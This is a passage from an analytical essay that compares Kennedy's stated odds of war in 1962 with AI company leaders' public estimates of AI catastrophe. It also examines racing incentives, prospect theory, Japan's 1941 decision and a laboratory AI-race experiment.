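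How far Kennedy would have gone is less certain. The military was ready to attack within two days if Khrushchev refused, and Ellsberg thought that war would probably have followed. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the Turkish trade publicly if the private offer failed. That suggests he would have conceded more before going to war. Even so, the concession was only a few obsolete missiles and some embarrassment with an ally. If Khrushchev had demanded West Berlin, Kennedy might have accepted much more risk before giving way.

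## What AI company leaders' stated odds of catastrophe mean

Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war comes from a remark that his speechwriter published after Kennedy's death. Leaders of AI companies state their odds of catastrophe in public while they are still building the technology, so there is little doubt about what they said, but it is far from clear what they meant.

Amodei gave his most recent figure in a June 2026 interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In July, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman for his odds (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, answered a similar question in August (Royle, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, 2026). Axios reported the other statements in the table, including Evan Hubinger's post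 on X.

| Speaker | Leads a company? | Date | Odds | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | None given |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, Anthropic | June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilisation collapses | None given |
| Elon Musk | Yes, xAI | Reported September 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None given |
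| Sundar Pichai | Yes, Google | 2025 | "pretty high" | AI destroys humanity | None given |
| Sam Altman | Yes, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Lila Ibrahim | No, executive at Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "not zero" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | No, research leader at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

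None of the four chief executives says when the disaster might happen, and two of them give no probability. Hubinger, who doesn't run a company, is the only person in the table who gives a probability, an event and a deadline.

Pichai called the "underlying risk" "pretty high", but in the same remark he called himself optimistic. He expected people to become more likely to rally and prevent a catastrophe as the risk rose, according to a 2025 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series. So his estimate of the chance of catastrophe after people respond could be quite low. Competition may work against the response he expects, because companies in Li Gan's model of a race respond to lower danger by speeding up.

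Altman told TMZ that anyone who could put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he was at statistics or predicting the future. In September he went further and said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Taken literally, this would rule out building anything with even a "very low" chance of extinction. He presumably meant that some risks are too small to count as gambles, but he has not said how small. He also said he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to stop, which is hard to reconcile with Stuart Russell's account of executives whose investors would fire them if they alone stopped.

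### Which disaster, and by when

Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom), meaning the chance that AI destroys humanity. He answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed result. Either he was speaking loosely, or "badly" covers everything short of a very good future, perhaps including permanent mass unemployment or a dictatorship that AI keeps in power.

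Amodei's other statements are more specific. *Experts are highly concerned*, a page of answers to common questions about AI risk, quotes an earlier remark in which he gave 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His June 2026 figure was for civilisational collapse. That would be a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, but people could survive it, so his odds of extinction may be well below 25%. Journalists often drop the distinction between collapse and extinction. Axios, for example, turned his range into "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5" that AI "wipes away our species".

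The causes of catastrophe behind these odds also vary. Axios divides experts' fears into people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. When its reporters ask AI leaders in private what worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen created with AI's help. A leader whose odds mostly reflect that fear may see his own company as a small part of the problem, since anyone can adapt the models that other developers make freely available.

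Hubinger's estimate concerns a technology that his company has not built. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he considers the risk from current models low and is worried about AI that improves itself. His figure therefore includes a guess about whether companies will build such systems. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave a conditional warning. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and says "most people could die" if that happens. Someone who expects alignment to improve in time could agree with him and still give low odds of catastrophe.

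A 2026 survey shows how much the definition of catastrophe matters. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about 24 risks from AI. According to a later column in Axios's *Behind the Curtain* series, the researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. The categories overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Both figures assume that people work to reduce the risks. Without that work, the researchers put the chances above 20%.

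The survey defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage in 2005, so a single very expensive cyberattack could qualify. A researcher could put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 12% and the chance of human extinction at well under 1%. The survey suggests that people who don't sell AI also give double-digit odds of serious harm, but it can't confirm Amodei's or Hubinger's estimates, which were for something much worse. Hubinger's figure is high even among experts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, three-quarters of them gave 12% or less for extinction by 2100, a much longer period.

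The numbers are also closer to expressions of concern than to measurements. Amodei had given a range of 10% to 25% by 2025, and he gave the same range in June 2026, despite rapid progress in AI in between. He probably uses the range to say that the risk is serious but that disaster is not the most likely outcome, although new evidence about the danger and about safety methods could have cancelled out exactly. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Ibrahim declined to go beyond "not zero" because anything more would be "just me guessing". The difference between her answer and Amodei's may therefore reflect how willing each of them is to guess in public more than how worried they are.

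### Whether they mean it

One commercial explanation for the warnings is that they are advertising, which Cal Newport calls "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Another is regulatory capture, in which a company frightens governments into passing rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of this, according to a journalist in a discussion on the public television station TPT. Yann LeCun does too, according to Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that Amodei conveniently wants rules that Anthropic can afford.

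Some of these leaders were worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. These early concerns cannot have been product advertising, but Altman would soon need donors and researchers for a new laboratory, and a warning about the end of humanity could help attract both.

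Altman's warnings have become milder as OpenAI has had more to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if company leaders' warnings were mainly advertising. In 2023 he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and by July 2026 he thought the odds were very low. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, or he may be reassuring investors and regulators now that OpenAI has more to lose. His tone still varies with the occasion. On 3 September 2026 he said the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later he told would-be founders that OpenAI's newest model gave them "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. Both statements could be true, but his public remarks are a poor guide to what he believes.

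The leaders of larger technology companies have generally not talked about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told an interviewer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Nvidia still became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so a company evidently doesn't need to predict catastrophe to sell AI.

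A warning is more believable when it could harm the speaker's interests. Hubinger posted his warning weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and it may have complicated the sale, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Some people still took it for fear marketing, but that seems unlikely because he also said that the company had no plan for solving alignment for superintelligence.

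In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic again warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The list of risks takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

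Such lists are weak evidence of what executives believe, because a company includes them partly to protect itself from lawsuits and so has good reason to mention even remote dangers. Anthropic also says its models could develop so quickly that it will be unable to put adequate safety measures in place. This passage is more informative than the talk of extinction because in it Anthropic warns shareholders that it might itself build unsafe AI, whereas Amodei's 25% describes the future of AI in general.

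Amodei also has a personal reason to go ahead, apart from marketing and competition. In a 2025 podcast interview, he said he got very angry when people called him a doomer, and he spoke about his father's death. According to Fortune (2025), the loss drives both his hurry to obtain AI's benefits and his warnings about its risks. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will value success highly, and so will tolerate more risk than someone who expects only better software.

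Amodei and Hubinger probably mean what they say. They have been consistent, and Hubinger's post would have been an awkward way to help his employer. There is less evidence about Musk, but one of his remarks comes close to openly accepting the risk. In July 2025, after his company released a new model, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

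### "Others would build it anyway"

AI leaders who believe in the danger often justify going ahead by saying that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. This implies that their own company adds nothing to the total risk, or even reduces it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been if the company had never existed.

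If he is right, we can't tell from his 25% estimate how much risk he is willing to add. Even someone unwilling to add any risk would build AI if doing so made a catastrophe less likely. His claim therefore matters more than the size of his estimate, and we can use a simple model to show what the claim depends on.

Suppose that only the first company to build superintelligence matters. If our company stays out, a rival gets there first, and its system has a chance b of causing a catastrophe. If our company joins, it has a chance w of coming first with a safer system, whose chance of causing a catastrophe is a. Its presence also changes the danger from rivals by an amount h, which is positive if they hurry and negative if they copy its precautions. The company's added risk is then

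w × a + (1 − w) × (b + h) − b,

which simplifies to

(1 − w) × h − w × (b − a).

The first term is the effect on everyone else, and the second is the benefit of sometimes replacing a more dangerous winner. The table uses a risk of 30% for a rival and 20% for the company, and a one-in-three chance that the company wins.

| Effect on rivals | Total risk if the company joins | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
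| 5 points safer | 23.3% | −6.7 points |
| No change | 26.7% | −3.3 points |
| 5 points more dangerous | 30% | 0 |
| 10 points more dangerous | 33.3% | +3.3 points |

A company that is clearly more careful than its rivals can still increase the total risk by making them rush. It has only a one in three chance of winning in their place, but the rush it causes adds risk whenever one of them wins.

The case for joining is weaker if every powerful system is dangerous, not only the first. Suppose two companies each have an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 28%. If a third company joins with a risk of only 5%, the overall risk rises to about 31%, because the two more dangerous systems are still there. To keep the overall risk from rising, the third company would have to reduce each rival's risk from 15% to below 13%.

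Amodei relies on this kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they happen quietly.

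The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from Amodei, and it concerns practices that attract staff. A rival could copy such a practice without becoming much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Amodei also admits to "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but being ahead "accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate either effect, so we can't tell from his account whether h is positive or negative. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% when a third company joins a race between two. The companies in that model are all equally careful, so a safer newcomer would add less risk, but it would still have a large increase to offset.

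Every company can defend racing by saying that it is safer than its rivals, and each then races harder because it believes this, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". OpenAI's founders were worried about AI's dangers, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do the work more carefully. Founding each company may have looked like a way to reduce the risk, but together the two decisions put more companies in the race. The belief is also convenient, because it lets people do work that they find exciting and that could make them very rich. A particular company may still be right that it is safer, but its leaders are badly placed to judge.

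The assumption that AI development would continue anyway also needs testing. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones held back. In September he told CBS News that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). By November he still thought a pause was impossible and undesirable, but he was proposing laws to control the pace. If slowing down is feasible, less of the danger is inevitable and more of it comes from companies choosing to go fast.

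Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than it may sound, because a person can believe that building AI safely is possible and still expect a one in four chance that people will fail to do it.

### Amodei's objection to "grim cosmic dice"

In the November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers decide how to train a model, how closely to examine its workings, and whether to hold it back if something looks wrong. He writes that good choices could make the risk "very small", though never zero.

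Amodei is right that the odds of an AI catastrophe are not fixed. Kennedy lowered the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis by agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A figure like Amodei's 25% is therefore a forecast of how well people will behave, including the staff of his own company. If he believes that good choices would make the risk very small, he must also think there is a substantial chance that people will choose badly.

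If Amodei can improve the choices that affect the odds of catastrophe, he has a reason to stay involved. But the fact that these choices matter also makes companies more responsible for the danger. A company that had no way to reduce the risk could blame a catastrophe on bad luck, but one that could have reduced it first has to explain why it didn't wait. Amodei's explanation is that other people would have gone ahead without reducing the risk.

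Part of the risk does resemble a throw of dice for any one company. Amodei decides what Anthropic does, but he can't control or reliably predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do. Some facts are also beyond anyone's control, such as whether present alignment methods will work on superintelligence. More research could reveal whether they will. The more the danger depends on facts like these, the more it matters whether companies wait for the research.

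### Beside Kennedy's odds

The estimates that Kennedy and Amodei gave are similar in size but differ in almost every other respect.

| | Kennedy, October 1962 | Amodei, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 20% as the blockade began; one in three to even as he later remembered the crisis | 25%; 10–25% |
| Event | War with the Soviet Union, which might have stayed conventional | Things go "really, really badly"; civilisation collapses |
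| Duration | Days | No limit given |
| Reversibility | He could end most of the danger by making a deal | His company could stop, but its rivals could continue |
| Added risk | A large share, since he chose the blockade over private talks | Below zero, by his own account |

Kennedy's figures are for war of any kind. If such a war had an even chance of becoming nuclear, his 20% would imply a 10% chance of nuclear war, which is the bottom of Amodei's range. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a vast number of people, but most of the weapons were American and much of the world would probably have survived. The extinction Hubinger describes would leave no survivors and no later generations.

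The time span makes an even bigger difference. Kennedy ran a 20% risk for a few days. A leader who ran that risk every two weeks would have about a 0.3% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. Amodei's 25%, if spread evenly over 20 years, is about 1.4% a year, and Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. Kennedy was therefore accepting far more risk per day than either of them.

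Small risks add up, however. If the chance of catastrophe is r each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

A risk of 1% a year comes to about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99^20) and about 40% over 50. The 20-year figure is nearly the risk Kennedy saw when the blockade began. A leader who would refuse an 18% risk taken all at once might accept 1% a year for 20 years, because no single year looks frightening. The same reasoning applies to nuclear deterrence. By keeping large arsenals for decades, governments may have accepted more nuclear risk in total during ordinary years than Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis.

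The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, but AI is improving quickly, so the danger may be rising. If the yearly risk started at 1% and doubled every year, the total after five years would be about 28%. Amodei describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he expects much of the risk to come soon. If all of the 25% risk he estimates fell within five years, it would average more than 5% a year.

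The danger may also depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether a method of controlling superintelligence has a fatal flaw. Two years of safe use would then be good evidence that the method worked, and the remaining risk would fall. If the risk of an accident were instead a constant 1% a year, two safe years would still leave about a 17% chance of catastrophe over the next 18 years. AI leaders rarely say which kind of danger they mean, although it affects how much reassurance they should take from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

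Kennedy could also undo his decision more easily than Anthropic's leaders could undo theirs. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, most of the immediate danger passed within hours. Anthropic's leaders could stop adding to the risk by closing the company, but its rivals would still have what they had learned from its products and published research, and they could hire its staff.

Kennedy and Amodei each believed that holding back would be dangerous too, so neither saw his stated odds as a risk added to an otherwise safe world. Kennedy told his advisers that their risks would increase if he did nothing about the missiles, and Amodei says the world would be in more danger without Anthropic. But Kennedy had intermediate options, such as trying private talks before imposing a blockade, and so does an AI company, which could do safety research without trying to build the most capable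 models. The claim that others would build such models anyway may be a good reason to care about AI safety, but it takes a further argument to show that the best response is to compete to build them.

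## Whether fear of losing leads to larger gambles

Kennedy risked war without expecting military defeat, so his choices cannot show whether a leader who expected defeat would gamble more. Researchers have studied this question using laboratory experiments, past wars and company accounts.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

The main psychological reason to expect larger gambles comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people compare possible results with a reference point, usually what they have now or expected to have. They treat anything below that point as a loss, and they will often take a gamble to avoid a loss when they would refuse the same gamble for an equal gain.

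In one experiment, people imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds. They then chose between another 500 for certain and a coin toss for another 1,000 or nothing, and 84% took the certain 500. Other people imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and a coin toss to lose 1,000 or nothing, and 69% chose the toss. Yet both groups had the same choice, between ending up with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

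In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated how much a typical person values a gain or loss of size x:

Gain: x^0.88

Loss: −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each further pound matter slightly less than the one before. Losing 1,000 therefore hurts less than twice as much as losing 500, which makes the coin toss attractive. The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

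The acceptance threshold alone implies that a leader who considers defeat terrible will accept more risk. Prospect theory adds that two leaders who face identical outcomes can have different thresholds if one sees second place as a loss and the other sees it as a missed gain.

Prospect theory predicts that people are most likely to gamble when a loss looks almost certain and the gamble offers a way to avoid it. Even then, Kahneman and Tversky expected exceptions near ruin, such as when a loss would force someone to sell their house. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy insurance. The theory therefore predicts caution from a leader who expects to do tolerably well and sees a 2% chance of catastrophe. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose between imaginary sums of money, which is a very different decision from whether to risk human extinction.

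### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States looks like a gamble of this kind. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 its troops occupied southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, writes that this deprived Japan of 80% of the oil it needed. To restore trade, Japan would have had to withdraw from Indochina and China. Its other option was to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which its leaders believed would mean war with the United States, whose industrial capacity was ten times Japan's.

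Japan's leaders knew how dangerous war with the United States would be. A paper prepared for a conference with the emperor on 6 September 1941 said it was almost impossible to expect the United States to surrender. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned that he could win battles for six months or a year but had no confidence about a longer war. The leaders hoped that the Americans would tire of the fighting and settle.

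But Japan's leaders also saw little hope in waiting. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, the head of the board that planned the war economy expected the blockade to cause Japan's collapse within two years. On 5 September the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan was like a seriously ill patient who might slowly decline without an operation. Operating would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. Konoye, who was prime minister, heard the remark and recorded it in *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* (1946).

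Nagano's comparison closely matches the situation in which prospect theory predicts a gamble. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, looked for the same pattern in transcripts of the leaders' meetings. They found that speakers' reference points were systematically related to how risky their recommended policies were, and that the group saw itself as choosing between losses.

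This is better evidence than a historian's guess about what the leaders felt, but it does not prove that fear of loss caused the decision. Someone who already wanted war had good reason to describe peace as a loss. The leaders also had a more ordinary reason to hurry, because they expected their navy to fall from 70% of American tonnage in late 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Anyone who thought war was inevitable would have preferred to fight it sooner. Record quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers the decision rational and describes a long, agonised debate between "two repugnant alternatives".

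At the September conference, Nagano argued that Japan faced national ruin whether it fought or gave in. If so, the value of holding back, V_H, equals the value of catastrophe, C, and the formula gives an acceptance threshold of 100%. A leader who believes this will take any gamble that has some chance of success.

Japan may have had a less dangerous way to get oil. Konoye describes a planning board report that synthetic fuel plants costing two billion yen could produce four million tons of oil by the end of 1944. The board expected conquest of the Dutch East Indies to yield at most 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second, because the defenders would destroy the oil fields. Leaders who see only a choice between surrender and war may overlook such an alternative. However, the synthetic fuel forecast may have been optimistic, and Konoye had reason to make the supporters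 of war look foolish.

Fear of loss also cannot explain how Japan got into this position. On 2 July, before the United States froze Japanese assets, Japan's leaders had decided to expand southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. American sanctions were hurting Japan by then, but it was also trying to build a larger empire.

### Levy's objections

Jack Levy's *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (2003) reviews the theory's uses and the problems of applying it to politics. One of his main objections is that the theory does not explain how people choose their reference points, so researchers often have to choose one after the event.

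Prospect theory's prediction for Japan depends on the choice of reference point. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor at the conferences, said that giving in would throw away Japan's gains from its wars with China and Russia and from its seizure of Manchuria. If the reference point includes those conquests, withdrawal is an enormous loss. But if the reference point is Japan's position in 1936, before the full-scale invasion of China, withdrawal from China and Indochina mostly returns the country to where it was, and fighting the United States becomes a gamble for gain. Prospect theory would then predict that Japan would refuse the gamble. A historian who knows about Pearl Harbor can easily choose the reference point that makes the theory fit. Levi and Whyte partly avoid this problem by taking the reference points from what the leaders said at the time.

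Levy's other objection is that the theory describes individuals, while governments make decisions through groups and organisations. In October 1941 Japan's navy privately wanted to avoid war but would say only that it left the decision to the prime minister. An army official said the army could restrain its own officers if the navy openly declared it did not want war. The navy replied that it could not say so formally. Japan could therefore move towards war even though many of the individuals involved would have refused the gamble, which a theory of how one person feels about losses cannot explain.

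In laboratory experiments, people choose between a certain loss and a gamble, but leaders rarely have an option whose outcome is certain. Tojo, then war minister, believed, for example, that the United States would demand more if Japan yielded.

### Leaders who gamble to save their rule

A leader may gamble to stay in power even if the country would be better off accepting a small loss. Suppose a president can end a war now with a minor defeat, or fight on with a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of disaster. If victory is worth 100 to the country, a minor defeat 60 and a disaster 0, fighting on is worth 10 on average, compared with 60 for settling. But if voters will remove the president after any defeat, settling guarantees removal, while fighting on gives the president a 10% chance of staying in office.

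George Downs and David Rocke analyse this problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Even if the president in the example fears losses no more than other people do, he has a selfish reason to gamble, because a disaster would leave him no worse off than a small defeat. Voters who punish every defeat to discourage reckless wars can therefore encourage a leader to continue a war he is losing.

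Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), considers what happens to leaders after they lose power. Democratic leaders usually keep their lives and freedom. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat. But leaders of partly repressive regimes may face exile, prison or death after one, so they have little more to lose from a disastrous one. Goemans applies this to Germany in the First World War, whose leaders expanded their war aims as their prospects worsened. In February 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

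An AI catastrophe could also kill the leader who caused it, which weakens the incentive to gamble. This deterrent is weaker for a ruler who expects to be executed if a rival wins than for a democratic president or chief executive who can expect a comfortable retirement. The leader's personal fate after losing may therefore affect willingness to gamble more than whether the leader runs a state or a company.

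### Companies in trouble

In *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (1980), Edward Bowman found that in most of the industries he studied, companies whose profits varied more from year to year had lower average profits. We might expect the reverse, because investors usually demand a higher return for taking more risk. He suggested in *Risk Seeking by Troubled Firms* (1982) that poor performance could lead managers to take more risk, and he found signs of this in companies' annual reports.

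Variable profits are a poor measure of how much risk managers intended to take. Suppose two companies take the same risks and both earn 10% a year for four years. In the fifth year, one earns 10% again and the other loses 30%. The unlucky company's average return falls to 2% and its profits become much more variable, so it looks like a poor performer that gambled. Some of Bowman's pattern could come from bad luck like this.

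James March and Zur Shapira present a more detailed model in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992). In it, managers focus either on a target or on the point at which the company would run out of resources. Managers who focus on a target they haven't reached take more risk the further they fall behind. Managers who focus on survival take less risk as the company gets closer to ruin. A company with six months' money left might therefore spend it all on a new product or cut its spending to the minimum, depending on its managers' focus. The model shares a weakness with prospect theory, since an outsider may have to guess afterwards what the managers were focusing on.

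Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argue instead, in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), that people and organisations under threat consider less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they already know how to do. These responses can help when the danger is familiar but may be disastrous when it is new.

The Japanese army fits this description fairly well. Record writes that it was so preoccupied with the war in China that it never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. The navy fits less well. Its plan to attack Pearl Harbor was bold and new, and Morton writes that the naval staff adopted it after Yamamoto threatened to resign.

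Rigidity does not necessarily make an organisation safer. If an AI company usually responds to competition by training a larger model and releasing it sooner, falling back on habit means racing. Its leaders may also notice fewer warnings, so they would miss some of the risk rather than knowingly accept it.

| Position | Prospect theory | March and Shapira | Threat rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the target | Cautious | Cautious near the target, bolder with large reserves | Little effect without a threat |
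| Behind, but survival is not in doubt | More willing to gamble | Takes more risk as the gap grows | Relies on familiar methods if it feels threatened |
| Close to ruin | Gambles if ruin otherwise looks almost certain | Cautious if thinking about survival, bold if thinking about the target | Relies heavily on familiar methods |

A well-funded AI company that has fallen behind belongs in the middle row, where two of the three theories predict more risk. A state that fears conquest belongs in the bottom row, where the predictions differ most. A threatened state could therefore be more careful than a company that is merely losing, even though the state has more to fear. An AI company's row depends partly on whether its leaders think losing the market would destroy the company.

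### A race between two imaginary companies

In a July 2026 paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race for a new technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, with each person representing a company. In every round, each player earned points and chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps.

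| Your move | Your points if your rival plays safe | Your points if your rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied won 50 points each. But a winner or joint winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

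The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose the unsafe move equally often, about 56% of the time. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks to predict how they played the race. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice didn't predict how they played.

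The researchers added the 10% version later. Its players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time, only eight percentage points more than players who faced a maximum risk of 90%. The difference is uncertain because the later group included a larger share of South Africans. It was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for players' nationality and other characteristics.

In a further search of the data, the clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that raises the chance of an unsafe move to about 70%. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make one later.

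The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move. This result was barely significant with players' first moves included (p = 0.048) and not significant without them (p = 0.11). After a round in which both had been unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to stay unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effects of the rival's move and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

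Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who like the unsafe move will often be leading. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The researchers did not assign players to positions at random, and they caution that their results do not show cause and effect.

### Fear or calculation

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the results partly as a fear of falling behind, but a player who only wanted to earn more could have behaved in much the same way. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose the unsafe move tie and earn 68 points each if neither has a setback. A player who always chooses the safe move against an unsafe rival loses and earns 5.4. The acceptance threshold for a player facing such a rival is therefore

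(68 − 5.4) / 68, or about 92%.

Always playing unsafe is better than always playing safe against a rival who always plays unsafe, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If the rival always plays safe, always playing safe is better when the maximum risk is above about 51%. So for players choosing between these two plans, the 60% and 90% versions are stag hunts, in which each player does best by matching the rival.

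A player can also play unsafe without risk by staying behind, because the loser cannot suffer a setback but still collects the extra points for unsafe moves. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. A player who plays unsafe in all nine rounds ties, but has a 90% chance of losing everything and so expects only 6.8 points. Some people who were behind may therefore have played unsafe to avoid danger.

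Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. It predicts that the most successful players always choose the unsafe option when the risk is low, but start with the safe option and then copy their rivals when the risk is high. The model fitted the results best when players responded only weakly to differences in earnings and often changed strategy at random. Their statistical analysis likewise left most of the variation between choices unexplained.

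The experiment is evidence that people may respond more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the danger, at least when a few pounds are at stake. It cannot show whether states or companies take larger gambles, because every player represented a company. Each player's unsafe moves also put only that player's earnings at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival and everyone else too.

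### An experiment that could compare states and companies

Researchers could compare states and companies by giving people identical choices and telling half of them that they lead a state and the other half that they lead a company. People would be paired as rivals, and one person in each pair would choose whether to race. That person would have a 60% chance of winning if they raced and a 30% chance if they held back. The winner would end with £10 and the loser with £5. Racing could also cause a catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing and cancel a donation to charity, to represent harm to the public.

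The researchers would also vary the reference point. Half of the people in each role would start with £5 and gain another £5 if they won. The others would start with £10 and lose £5 if their rival won. The final amounts are the same, so someone who cared only about their average earnings would race at any risk below 19% in either version.

Prospect theory predicts that people who start with more money will accept a much higher risk. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, and ignoring the donation and any misjudgement of probabilities, the threshold (the highest risk at which a person would race) is about 11% for people who start with £5 and about 21% for those who start with £10. The researchers would ask each person for their threshold. A computer would then draw a risk at random and race on the person's behalf if the risk was below that threshold, which would give people a reason to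 answer honestly.

If people playing states chose higher thresholds than people playing companies, the kind of actor would matter even when the consequences of losing were equal. If the thresholds differed only between the two starting amounts, how people saw defeat would matter more. Detecting a five-point difference between states and companies would take about 400 decision-makers in each role, assuming their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points.

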